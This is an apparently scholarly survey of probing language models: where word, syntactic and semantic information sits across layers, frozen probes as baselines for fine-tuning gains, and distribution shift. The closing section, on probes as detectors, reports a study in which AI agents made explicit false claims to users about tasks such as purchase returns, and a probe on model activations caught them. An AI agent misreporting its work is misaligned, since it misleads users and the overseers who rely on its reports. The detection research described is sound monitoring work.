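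It is less clear whether the later layers store lexical identity in a nonlinear form, as the 2025 version proposes. The neural networks outperformed the linear probes for several models in English, but in the multilingual comparison the linear probes scored 0.2 to 0.5 higher, with a smaller gap in deeper layers. The networks had only 64 hidden units, which may be too few to separate thousands of words. The published abstract reports only that lexical identity weakens.

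Li and Subramani suggest that models discard lexical identity to form compact representations that help with prediction. This explanation fits decoders, whose last layers have to predict the next word rather than preserve the current one. It doesn't explain why DeBERTa, which is not a decoder, had the steepest decline among the English models.

An October 2025 version of the paper, titled *Echoes of BERT*, covered eight linguistic tasks and reported that BERT's layer hierarchy persists in later models. The published version covers only lexical identity and inflection, so it is not evidence about the order of parsing and coreference. Its models all date from 2024 or earlier and have at most about 8 billion parameters.

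In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) tested larger models and more aspects of meaning. They used five encoders and five decoders, the largest of which was Qwen3-32B. Ridge regression probes predicted 58 properties of English words, such as how often a word occurs, how concrete it is and how pleasant people find it. For the control task, they shuffled the values among the words, and they measured selectivity in $R^2$ instead of accuracy.

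They then calculated an average depth for each property, weighting each layer by how much its selectivity exceeded that of the least selective layer. Frequency and other usage properties had shallower average depths than emotional, sensory and social meaning. The order was similar across models, with a rank correlation above 0.3 for every pair of models and above 0.7 for some pairs of the same type. This resembles the progression from surface features to meaning that Jawahar and colleagues described in BERT.

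The differences behind this order are often small. When the probes used activations from words in context, selectivity stayed at 80% to 90% of its peak through large parts of the network. Two properties can therefore have different average depths even though a probe could decode both from most layers. This pattern is close to the parallel bands that Niu and colleagues proposed for BERT.

The apparent location also depends on how the researcher obtains the activation. Tikhomirova and Wulff gave the models each word alone, in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and in 50 sentences from the web, averaging the results. Words alone produced later and sharper peaks. Adding context raised median selectivity by 0.112 and flattened the profile. The method affected the results about as much as the model did.

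### Layers that are easy to probe but harder to steer

*Steering* means adding a vector to a model's activations to push them towards a chosen property, such as the past tense. Li and Subramani found that steering can work less well in strongly compressed middle layers, even where a linear probe still decodes the property with high accuracy.

Compression was measured with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The table gives, for some of the models, the number of directions needed to account for 90% of the variance.

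| Model | Numbers per activation | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 768 | 461 | 451 | 446 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 838 | 1 | 914 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |

In the middle layers of the last three models, one direction accounts for at least 90% of the variance. A linear probe can still decode inflection from the other directions, because it can put a large weight on a direction along which activations vary only slightly.

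Compression and steering are correlated, but the cause is uncertain. In the 2025 version, Li and Subramani reported the largest drops in steering for the Qwen2.5 models, where the effect fell from about 1.0 to between 0.6 and 0.7. But the middle layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B are just as compressed by this measure. They also argue there that low dimensionality should make steering more effective, which is the opposite of what happened in Qwen2.5.

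These experiments measured how much steering changed the predictions of a classifier trained on the activations, but not how much it changed the text the models produced. The result therefore distinguishes how easily a probe can read a representation from how easily an added vector can change it. It doesn't show which layers the models rely on.

### Why the last layer is seldom best

For a decoder, the last layer is usually a poor choice for decoding what a word means. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that no combination of model and word property had its highest selectivity there. Even the last fifth of the layers rarely contained the best one in decoders, although the result for encoders depends on the measure:

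| Model type | Best layer in the last fifth, by selectivity | Best layer in the last fifth, by $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Decoders | 0.86% | 0.52% |
| Encoders | 7.41% | 29.66% |

If the best layers were spread evenly, about 20% would fall in the last fifth. The share for decoders is far below that on both measures. The share for encoders is below it on selectivity but above it on ordinary $R^2$. This difference between the measures may come partly from how the study calculates selectivity, which involves subtracting the probe's score on shuffled labels. Those scores were negative, between −0.58 and −0.01, so a layer where the probe badly overfits shuffled labels gets higher selectivity without predicting the real values any better.

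Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found a similar advantage for intermediate layers on 32 practical tasks from a benchmark for text vectors, including classification, clustering and reranking search results. Their main comparison covered BERT-base, Pythia-410M (a small decoder), and Mamba-370M, which carries a running summary through the text instead of using attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

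The researchers suggest that the last layer can become too specialised in the pretraining task, while intermediate layers keep useful features and discard noise. To examine this, they measured how widely a layer's activations spread. Let each row of the matrix $Z$ be one token's activation, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, which show how much of the total lies along each independent direction. The *matrix-based entropy* is

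$$S(Z)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

If four tokens have activations of equal length at right angles to one another, each $p_i$ is 1/4 and the entropy is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If all four activations point in the same direction, the entropy is 0. Low entropy therefore means the layer has compressed the tokens into few directions.

Skean and colleagues used seven measures:

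| Measure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Prompt entropy | How widely the tokens of one text spread |
| Dataset entropy | How widely the average activations of different texts spread |
| Effective rank | Roughly how many directions the activations occupy |
| Curvature | How sharply the path from one token's activation to the next turns |
| InfoNCE | Whether two altered copies of a text are closer to each other than to other texts |
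| LiDAR | How tightly altered copies of a text cluster compared with the distance between texts |
| DiME | How much better matching copies align than random pairs |

The altered copies contain small changes such as swapped characters. For curvature, let $z_k$ be the activation of token $k$ in a text of $L$ tokens and $v_k=z_{k+1}-z_k$ the step to the next token. The measure is the average angle between successive steps:

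$$\bar C=\frac{1}{L-2}\sum_{k=1}^{L-2}\arccos\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}$$

Prompt entropy dips sharply in the middle layers of decoders but stays much more even across BERT's layers. Image models trained to predict the next patch show the same dip, which suggests that it comes from training a model to predict what follows, not from anything particular to language.

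Compression is at best part of the explanation for why intermediate layers do well. BERT's intermediate layers also beat its last layer, although its entropy barely dips. In Pythia-410M, all the measures were strongly associated with task scores across layers, but neighbouring layers are similar, so any two quantities that change smoothly with depth are likely to be associated. The study's mathematical results don't settle the matter either. One of them relates the InfoNCE loss on $N$ texts to the information that the representation $Z$ holds about the input $X$, and to the entropy $H(Z)$ across the dataset:

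$$\log N-\text{InfoNCE}\ \leq\ I(X;Z)\ \leq\ H(Z)$$

A representation that is robust to small changes in the text must therefore have high entropy across different texts. The inequality does not predict which layer will meet that condition, or explain why the tokens within each text would be compressed at that layer.

The benchmark also includes tasks without a probe, such as clustering and reranking. These compare the vectors directly, so a few dominant dimensions can distort the result, whereas a linear probe can give those dimensions little weight. The advantage of intermediate layers could therefore be smaller for linear probes than the benchmark averages suggest.

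### Syntax and the middle layers

The largest body of evidence on layers concerns syntax. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles published or posted by the end of July 2025. Of these, 56 used probes and reported where syntactic information was easiest to recover. This was most often in the middle layers, although the studies generally described syntax as stronger there rather than only present there. They also differed over where "middle" ends and "upper" begins.

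The review supports a gradual change across layers better than a strict pipeline with separate stages. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results in the review's database, BERT and its variants together account for 58%, and 69% of the articles tested only English. The finding that syntax is strongest in the middle layers is therefore best supported for English encoders.

The evidence that models encode some syntax in decodable form is stronger than the evidence about where they encode it. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information, though researchers may be less likely to publish failures. The probes' success rates differed little between grammatical phenomena, whereas the models' own accuracy differed considerably. A successful probe is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles a construction, as Agarwal and colleagues also found.

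In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) examined what such a success includes. They trained structural probes, which predict distances between words in a grammatical tree, on BERT-large and two decoders, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They recovered each tree by joining the words with the set of links that had the smallest total predicted distance, then checked whether each true link was present.

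The probes found grammatical links much more accurately than the same procedure applied to the original activations. Their accuracy hardly depended on how predictable the words were, which is some evidence that they detect structure and not just familiar word combinations. But they were biased towards linking words that were close together. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", having three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

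The probes also made errors when another noun stood near the verb, as "cat" does in "The mouse by the cat moves", where the subject is "mouse". They did worse when the nearby noun matched the subject in number than when it differed. They also had difficulty with links deep inside a sentence. At a depth of ten in natural sentences, the trained probes did no better than the original activations.

These failures could come from the probe, the model or the choice of layer. The researchers used layer 16 in all three models because earlier work had found it best for grammatical links. Layer 16 is halfway up the two decoders but two-thirds of the way up BERT-large. Jawahar and colleagues found that BERT needed more layers to connect a verb with a distant subject, so a layer that works well on average may be wrong for the longest links.

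Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, reported the same middle-layer pattern for four sentence types, such as "She gave him a book" and "He fought his way to the top". The types formed the clearest clusters in BERT's middle layers, and a linear probe could distinguish them after layer 2. This is weak evidence that BERT represents abstract constructions, because the study used only 800 sentences and every example of one type contained the word "way". Liu and Wu describe no control task or text-only classifier that would show how much such words contributed to these results.

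### Choosing a layer

The choice of layer matters more in some models than in others. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that word meaning was decodable across a broad range of layers in RoBERTa-large. In Qwen3-32B, scores peaked sharply in the middle layers and were much lower towards both ends. A rule for choosing layers that was developed on RoBERTa could therefore fail on Qwen3.

The best layer also depends on which token the probe reads. When a word spans several tokens, Li and Subramani used the last one, Diego-Simón and colleagues averaged them all, and Liu and Wu used the first. The first is a reasonable choice in BERT, but in a decoder it cannot contain information about the rest of the word, so a low score could reflect the choice of token rather than the layer.

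In a conference talk on *Layer by Layer*, Skean (2025) advised researchers to test layers between 20% and 70% of the way through a model. This range is a useful start for general features but could miss the best layer for word identity, which is often near the input. Measures such as DiME, which need no labels, can guide the choice when labels are scarce. Choosing a layer this way improved the average benchmark score of Pythia-410M by 3%.

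With enough labels, training the same probe on every layer is safer. The layer should be chosen using development data, since picking the best of 64 layers on the test set would overstate the result. Publishing the scores for all layers also shows whether the chosen layer clearly outperforms the others or does about as well as its neighbors.

A researcher who probes only the last layer may conclude that a model lacks information that a linear probe could easily have found in a middle layer. Any fine-tuning gain measured against the last-layer probe's score will also be too large, because part of it comes from the choice of layer.

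## The frozen probe as a baseline for fine-tuning gains

A fine-tuned model's score reflects both what the model learned in pretraining and what it learned from the task's labels. A frozen probe helps to separate the two, because it learns from the same labels but can't change the model. With $P$ for the probe's score and $F$ for the fine-tuned model's, the fine-tuning gain is

$$G=F-P$$

Interpreting the gain also requires a floor, $R$: the score of the same kind of probe on a model with the same architecture but random weights. The *share recovered* is the part of the distance from the floor to the fine-tuned score that the probe covers:

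$$S=\frac{P-R}{F-R}$$

If the floor is 40, the frozen probe scores 70 and the fine-tuned model scores 80, fine-tuning gains 10 points over the probe. The probe recovers 30 of the 40 points between the floor and the fine-tuned score, or 75%.

A linear probe on a random-weight model usually scores well above chance, because the model's activations still encode word identity and some context. The pretrained model's probe score minus this baseline, $P-R$, therefore estimates how much information pretraining made linearly decodable, beyond what the architecture and labels provide.

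The gain shows how much task training improved on a linear readout, but not that training created new information. In the earlier example with two numbers, fine-tuning could add their product to the representation and raise accuracy from chance to 100%. The whole increase would count as gain, even though the frozen model already had the information.

The share recovered rises when the fine-tuned model is badly trained, exceeds 100% when the probe beats fine-tuning, and becomes unstable when the fine-tuned score is close to the floor. Papers that report it should therefore always include the floor, probe and fine-tuned scores.

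### Semantic roles before and after fine-tuning

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, used this measure to find out how much of the knowledge of "who did what to whom" comes from pretraining. They trained four small decoders, with 2 to 8 layers, from scratch on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text.

The test task presents semantic roles as questions. For "The dog took a long walk in the park", the question "Who took a walk?" has the agent, "the dog", as its answer. The model's input is the question, a separator token and the sentence. Two learned weight vectors score each token, one as the possible start of the answer and the other as the possible end. The F1 score measures the overlap between the predicted and correct words.

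The researchers compared three conditions, each with five random seeds. Full fine-tuning could change all the weights, while the probe condition kept the pretrained layers fixed. The floor condition used the same procedure as the probe, but with random weights in the layers instead of pretrained ones.

| | Tiny | Small | Base | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the layers (millions) | 0.4 | 3.2 | 18.9 | 56.7 |
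| Random-weight floor (F1) | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Probe | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Probe minus floor | 12.2 | 14.3 | 18.1 | 18.6 |
| Fine-tuning gain | 8.2 | 13.7 | 20.2 | 21.1 |
| Share recovered | 60% | 51% | 47% | 47% |

The share recovered falls as the models grow because the fine-tuning gain rises from 8 points to 21, while the probe's lead over the floor rises more slowly, from about 12 points to 19. The falling share therefore does not mean that pretraining contributes less in the larger models.

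Linear probing usually leaves the whole model frozen, but Griffiths and Musolesi trained the token embeddings along with these probes. The embeddings are the vectors that the model looks up for each token before its first layer. In the smallest model, they hold about 3.9 million numbers, nearly ten times as many as the frozen layers. Griffiths and Musolesi kept them trainable because the separator token had never been used as a separator in the models' earlier training, and the models might not have processed the input properly without some adjustment. They also point out that an embedding is the same wherever a token appears, so only the frozen layers can distinguish "the dog bit the child" from "the child bit the dog".

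In a stricter version, they froze every embedding except the separator's:

| | Tiny | Small | Base | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained layers (F1) | 23.9 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Random layers | 24.4 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| Difference | −0.5 | +0.5 | +2.7 | +3.6 |

Only the differences for the two larger models are statistically significant. Combined with the fine-tuned scores from the main experiment, these scores give a share recovered of about 8% for Base and 10% for Medium, compared with 47% before. Most of the original probe's advantage therefore depended on adapting the embeddings to the pretrained layers.

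The stricter test may underestimate what the layers contain, because one trainable vector has to convey the entire input format to the model. The researchers separately fitted linear probes to each layer during pretraining, with no adaptation to the task. These probes scored about 10 F1 points higher than probes on the embeddings, which is better evidence that the layers themselves carry role information.

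Griffiths and Musolesi also set individual neurons associated with agents to zero in the pretrained models before fine-tuning the models. This lowered the F1 score for agents by 2.9 points in the smallest model but raised it by 14.4 in the largest. Each result comes from one training run, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. In a similar test on existing models, with the layers frozen and five seeds, deleting agent neurons lowered the score by 9.4 points in the smaller GPT-2 and 0.8 in the larger one. Deleting random neurons had almost no effect. This suggests that larger models rely less on a few neurons for agents, but it doesn't help separate the contributions of pretraining and task training to the fine-tuned score.

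The study supports only the claim that pretraining gives even small decoders some decodable information about semantic roles and that fine-tuning adds much more. The models are tiny by current standards, and the largest was still improving when its pretraining stopped, so the shares should not be applied to larger models.

### How a weak probe inflates the gain

The same fine-tuned model can appear to have gained a lot or nothing, depending on the probe used as the baseline. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (Uddin, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) shows this with RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer encoder, on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

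The plain probe is a logistic regression on the last layer's activation for the review. The prompted probe adds "It was" and a blank to the review, and reads the activation at the blank. RoBERTa learned to fill in blanks during pretraining, so the prompt makes it more likely to represent a word such as "great" or "terrible" there. Zero-shot use needs no trained classifier. It compares the model's scores for positive and negative words in the blank, after subtracting each score's average over the training texts.

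The table shows accuracy on SST-2, averaged over three training subsets or seeds. Prompted fine-tuning trains the whole model to fill in the blank with the right kind of word.

| Training labels | Plain probe | Prompted probe | Fine-tuning | Prompted fine-tuning | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 69.92 | 86.54 | 86.09 | 92.43 | 92.89 |
| 128 | 74.58 | 87.96 | 89.95 | 92.93 | 93.00 |
| 512 | 82.87 | 89.79 | 92.85 | 94.00 | 92.74 |
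| 2,048 | 86.35 | 91.48 | 93.88 | 94.53 | 92.89 |
| 8,192 | 87.88 | 92.05 | 94.15 | 95.18 | 93.00 |

With 64 labels, ordinary fine-tuning scores 16.17 points above the plain probe but 0.45 points below the prompted one. If we use the accuracy of guessing, about 50%, in place of the missing random-weight floor, the plain probe recovers 55% of fine-tuning's gain over that floor and the prompted probe recovers 101%. The zero-shot score is almost 7 points above the fine-tuned one, so pretraining had already given RoBERTa more than enough information to recognise sentiment. A researcher with only the plain probe might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning taught the model much of what it needs for the task.

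The −0.45 figure is smaller than the variation between runs and comes from comparing a prompted probe with an unprompted fine-tuned model, so it is not evidence that fine-tuning did harm. When both use the prompt, fine-tuning gains 5.89 points. This comparison somewhat favours fine-tuning, because the prompted model starts with its pretrained ability to score words in the blank, while the probe must learn its weights from the labels.

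The problem shrinks with more labels but remains at 8,192, where the gain is 6.27 points when neither side uses a prompt and 3.13 when both do. The label counts also omit 1,024 labelled examples that every trained method used to choose its settings, so the smallest experiment does not test what someone could achieve with only 64 labels.

A prompt does not always help a probe. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the plain probe scored 78.01 with 512 labels and the prompted probe 72.96. Fine-tuning scored 80.31, so using the prompted probe as the baseline would exaggerate the gain from fine-tuning.

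Giving the probe more activations can make it a better or worse baseline, depending on the datasets. Uddin and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on activations from 16 prompts and the top 12 layers. With 512 labels, fine-tuning's average gain over the probe on 11 datasets fell from 3.13 points with the single-prompt probe to 0.76 with this larger one. On six other datasets, which were not used to develop the method, the gain rose from 1.38 points to 2.84. Researchers therefore have to use development data to choose the format and the probe for each task.

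### Matching the probe and the fine-tuned model

A fair comparison gives both sides the same resources and the same opportunity to do well.

| What to match | How a mismatch distorts the gain |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | The score changes for reasons unrelated to task training |
| Labelled data | Extra training or development examples look like an effect of updating the model |
| Tuning effort | A poorly fitted probe makes the gain too large, and poor fine-tuning makes it too small |
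| Layer | The probe may miss information that another layer makes easy to decode |
| Pooling | Averaging may hide a signal that fine-tuning learns to collect at one token |
| Input format | A prompt may expose information on one side only |
| Seeds and data subsets | A lucky or unlucky run can create a gain or hide one |

A matched comparison can use different settings for the probe and the fine-tuned model. Griffiths and Musolesi trained their probes with a learning rate of 0.001 and their fine-tuned models with rates at least 25 times lower, because changing all the weights quickly can damage a pretrained model. Each method needs its own search over settings, using the same development data and enough training that further effort would make little difference.

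Repeating the comparison on different training subsets matters most when labels are scarce. With 64 labels, the plain SST-2 probe had a standard deviation of 6.38 points across three training subsets, so a single subset could easily have made the gain from fine-tuning look several points larger or smaller. Training both methods on the same subsets and averaging the paired differences removes some of this variation.

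*Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (Johny and Sankoorikal, 2026) shows how much these details can matter outside language. It re-examines a study by Dani and Liebe of models that detect epileptic seizures in EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Dani and Liebe had continued pretraining each model's last block on unlabelled recordings before fitting a probe. The comparison with a frozen probe works the same way here as it does for supervised fine-tuning.

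Dani and Liebe reported AUROC gains of 36.2 points for the model BIOT and 29.5 for CBraMod, on a scale from 0 to 100. Johny and Sankoorikal found that, by default, the released code loaded the pretrained weights for the frozen probe but started the adapted model from random weights. The CBraMod probe also read the output of a layer meant for reconstructing the input, with dropout still on.

With both problems corrected, the gain was −0.6 points for BIOT, with a 95% interval from −3.8 to +2.6, and +0.01 for CBraMod. No tested configuration reproduced the whole original table, so it is uncertain whether these faults fully explain the published numbers.

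A probe on random weights would have raised suspicion earlier. On the two test patients in the original split, a probe on randomly initialized BIOT reached 90.1, compared with 55.0 on the pretrained weights. An adapted model that started from random weights could therefore seem far better than the frozen pretrained one without having learned anything useful. The advantage of random weights disappeared when the researchers rotated which patients they held out.

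Tuning the probes also reduced gains that were smaller to begin with. On a second set of recordings, BIOT's gain fell from 9.2 points with a fixed training recipe to 1.7 after a search over 30 settings for every probe. The search raised the frozen model's score from 51.3 to 73.6, so the fixed recipe had suited it poorly. Across 18 related comparisons with tuned probes, the gains ranged from −1.1 to +5.7 points. Twelve were statistically equivalent to zero within a margin of 3 points, and six were inconclusive. Adaptation may still have small benefits, but with tuned probes there is no longer evidence for large ones.

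### Why some encoder developers evaluate frozen models

A frozen probe can help judge pretraining as well as fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can hide differences between pretrained models. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (Dervishi, Videau and LeCun, 2026) argues that encoder developers have relied too heavily on fine-tuned scores, which makes it hard to tell whether a good result comes from the pretrained model or from fine-tuning.

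One paper compared a modernised BERT with CrossBERT, its authors' own design. BERT's layers have to both represent the text and reconstruct the hidden tokens. In CrossBERT, the main encoder sees only the visible tokens, and a small separate network uses the encoder's output to predict the hidden ones. Developers can discard this network after pretraining, so the encoder's last layer need not specialise in reconstruction.

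The table gives average scores on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Dervishi and colleagues trained the first three models themselves on the same text. The other three are published models trained with more data and computation.

| Encoder | Fine-tuned | Linear probe | Fine-tuning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.4 | 67.4 | 19.0 |
| CrossBERT | 86.6 | 73.8 | 12.8 |
| Electra | 87.8 | 76.9 | 10.9 |
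| ModernBERT | 90.5 | 71.2 | 19.3 |
| NeoBERT | 88.8 | 58.7 | 30.1 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 91.4 | 81.3 | 10.1 |

BERT and CrossBERT are almost tied after fine-tuning, but their probe scores differ by 6.4 points. NeoBERT beats both when fine-tuned but has by far the lowest probe score. A large gain from fine-tuning can therefore reflect activations that are hard to use without further training, rather than especially effective fine-tuning.

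Fitting all the GLUE probes for a model with 250 million parameters takes less than five minutes on one H100 GPU, so a developer can repeat the frozen evaluation throughout pretraining to see whether the representation is improving.

Some of the gains in the table probably come from weak probes. Each probe used the average of the last layer's activations and at most 10,000 training examples, far fewer than the largest GLUE tasks provide. The researchers expect that attention pooling would shrink these gains. For BERT, moving the probe three layers down raised its score from 67.4 to 70.2. The ranking of encoders is more reliable than the size of any one gain, but it could also change if the best layer or pooling rule differs between models.

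Dervishi and colleagues also report that BERT's frozen scores get worse as the model grows, even while its fine-tuned scores improve. The two largest BERT models, with more than 500 million parameters, had lower frozen scores than one a tenth of their size. Reading earlier layers reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. The best score from any layer tested was 70.2 for a model with 239 million parameters and 66.6 for one with 1.21 billion. The researchers attribute the decline to larger models specialising more in token reconstruction. However, the larger BERT models also trained unstably, which could account for part of the drop.

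A high score on GLUE probes does not guarantee a generally useful representation. Electra, which learns to spot tokens that another network has replaced, had the best probe score of the three models trained for the study. But on a benchmark of sentence vectors it averaged 22.4, compared with 42.1 for BERT and 53.6 for CrossBERT, and it scored zero on retrieving relevant texts. For this benchmark, the encoder stayed frozen and only a small pooling network was trained on top.

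### What fine-tuning changes inside BERT

*To Tune or Not to Tune?* (Peters, Ruder and Smith, 2019) compared freezing and fine-tuning in two leading pretrained models of the time, and found that the better choice depended on how similar the pretraining task was to the target task. A fine-tuning gain is therefore specific to the model and task it was measured on.

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) examined what changes inside the model. They fine-tuned BERT-base separately on MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage) and dependency parsing, and trained new edge probes on each fine-tuned model. The table shows how much the probes' F1 scores changed from those on the original BERT.

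| Probe task | Original BERT | Random weights | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −13.61 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 |
| Constituents | 84.35 | −12.88 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 |
| Dependencies | 95.45 | −18.19 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 |
| Semantic roles | 92.87 | −15.04 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 |
| Coreference | 95.72 | −6.15 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 |
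| Relations | 79.50 | −40.53 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 |

Fine-tuning removed little of the linguistic information that these probes could find. Many of the changes are about as large as the variation between fine-tuning runs, roughly 0.7 points, and nearly all are much smaller than the drop from using random weights. Because edge probes are nonlinear, they could have missed information becoming harder for a linear probe to decode. The researchers also trained each probe afresh, so the results do not show whether a fixed probe would still work after fine-tuning.

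To find which layers changed, Merchant and colleagues measured the similarity between every pair of tokens in the original and fine-tuned models, then correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation near 1 means that fine-tuning left the tokens' relative similarities nearly unchanged. After MNLI training, the correlation was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original up to layer 7, while the parsing model diverged from layer 4 or 5.

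Freezing the lower layers during fine-tuning confirmed the pattern. MNLI accuracy held up as long as the last two layers were trainable. SQuAD performance fell noticeably when three or fewer layers were trainable, and parsing performance fell with even fewer layers frozen. So fine-tuning can produce a sizeable gain by changing just a few layers.

Probes on the original BERT already labelled dependencies with an F1 of 95.45, yet parsing required the deepest changes of the three tasks. An edge probe only labels links that the dataset supplies, so even a high score is a poor baseline for the gain on full parsing.

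### When the gain reverses under distribution shift

The fine-tuning gain also depends on the test data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probes on image models in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They trained on one kind of image, such as sketches of objects, and tested on similar images as well as different ones, such as photographs and paintings of those objects.

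| Method | Accuracy on similar images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Fine-tuning scored 2.2 points higher than the probe on images similar to the training data, but 6.9 points lower under distribution shift. It did worse than the probe on eight of the ten shifted test sets, and the other two were designed to resemble the training data closely.

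Their explanation starts with a simplified model that turns an input $x$ into features $Bx$ and applies a linear output layer $v$, so that $f(x)=v\cdot Bx$. For squared error on examples $(x_i,y_i)$, the gradient with respect to $B$ is

$$\nabla_B=\sum_i 2\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,v\,x_i^\top$$

If an input direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training example, each $x_i^\top u$ is zero, and so is $\nabla_B u$. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only along directions that occur in the training data. The output layer adjusts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones, which matter for unfamiliar inputs.

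Suppose, for example, that the correct output is $2x_1+2x_2$ and pretraining has produced one feature, $x_1+x_2$. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with output 2. A linear probe leaves the feature unchanged and learns to multiply it by 2. This gives the correct output for every input, including (0, 1), which was not in the training data.

Fine-tuning can also change the feature, which we can write as $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, with both weights starting at 1. Let the output weight $v$ start at 0. Since $x_2$ is zero in the training example, $b_2$ never changes. For very small training steps, $v^2-b_1^2$ stays constant as well, so it remains at its starting value of −1. Training ends when the output is right, which gives two conditions:

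$$v\,b_1=2,\qquad v^2=b_1^2-1$$

The solution is $b_1\approx1.60$ and $v\approx1.25$. The fine-tuned model computes $2x_1+1.25x_2$. It gives the correct answer for (1, 0) but 1.25 instead of 2 for (0, 1).

The remedy is to fit the linear probe first and use its weights as the starting output layer for fine-tuning. In the example, $v$ then starts at 2, the training error is already zero, and fine-tuning changes nothing. With imperfect features, some error remains and fine-tuning still changes the features, but the output layer no longer has to be learned from scratch at the same time. Kumar and colleagues proved that this order avoids the damage in the simplified model with perfect pretrained features. Their evidence for real networks is experimental.

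The experiments support fitting the probe before fine-tuning better than they support every detail of the proposed mechanism. On one animal dataset, fine-tuning alone moved the features by an average distance of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The difference is small but in the predicted direction. Fitting the probe first reduced both distances to roughly a twentieth. Simple overfitting is unlikely to explain the results, because fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and the linear probe 67.1% even when the researchers used the shifted test data to decide when to stop.

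Some findings about BERT are consistent with this mechanism. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD changed the representations of text from the same dataset much more than those of Wikipedia sentences. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) describes one setting in which fine-tuning reduced performance. The representations of the training and test sets also diverged most in that setting after fine-tuning. Neither result shows that uneven changes cause errors on unfamiliar text.

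More recent tests on language do not show a general advantage for frozen models. Uddin and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on one collection of reviews and tested them on others. Their frozen method combines many prompts and layers and often uses a nonlinear classifier, so it is more powerful than a linear probe. When trained on 512 SST-2 examples, the frozen method scored 91.44% on film and business reviews from other sources, compared with 90.57% for fine-tuning. With 8,192 examples, fine-tuning scored higher, 93.14% to 92.45%. Fine-tuning also scored higher when averaged over six training datasets with 512 labels each, 91.10% to 90.17%.

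These shifts are milder than some in the image experiments, because every test set still consists of reviews with positive or negative labels. The experiment also did not include fine-tuning from a fitted probe, so it does not show whether Kumar and colleagues' remedy helps language models.

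## The frozen probe as a detector

A probe that has to classify each input needs a threshold and a rule for combining the scores of all the tokens in a conversation. Both have to work on inputs that differ from the training data.

### From a score to a decision

A high AUROC can hide poor performance at the low false-positive rates that most detectors need. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that carry out tasks such as returning a purchase and then report to the user. A language model judged whether each report was truthful. The researchers ran the transcripts through a frozen open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a logistic regression on its activations to detect explicit false claims. They scored each run by the highest-scoring token in the agent's messages.

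The test data contained 37 runs with a false claim and 295 without one. The AUROC was 0.979, but the share of false claims that the probe caught depended heavily on the threshold:

| False-positive rate per harmless turn | Runs with a false claim that the probe caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

AUROC conceals this difference because it averages the true-positive rate (TPR) over every possible false-positive rate (FPR), from 0 to 1:

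$$\text{AUROC}=\int_0^1 \text{TPR}(u)\,du$$

Here $\text{TPR}(u)$ is the true-positive rate when the false-positive rate is $u$. False-positive rates below 1% have only a hundredth of the weight in the average. A detector that caught nothing at false-positive rates below 2% and everything at 2% or above would have an AUROC of 0.98.

Low false-positive rates matter because harmful inputs are usually rare. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is harmful, the share of alarms that are correct is

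$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful messages with a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 messages, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

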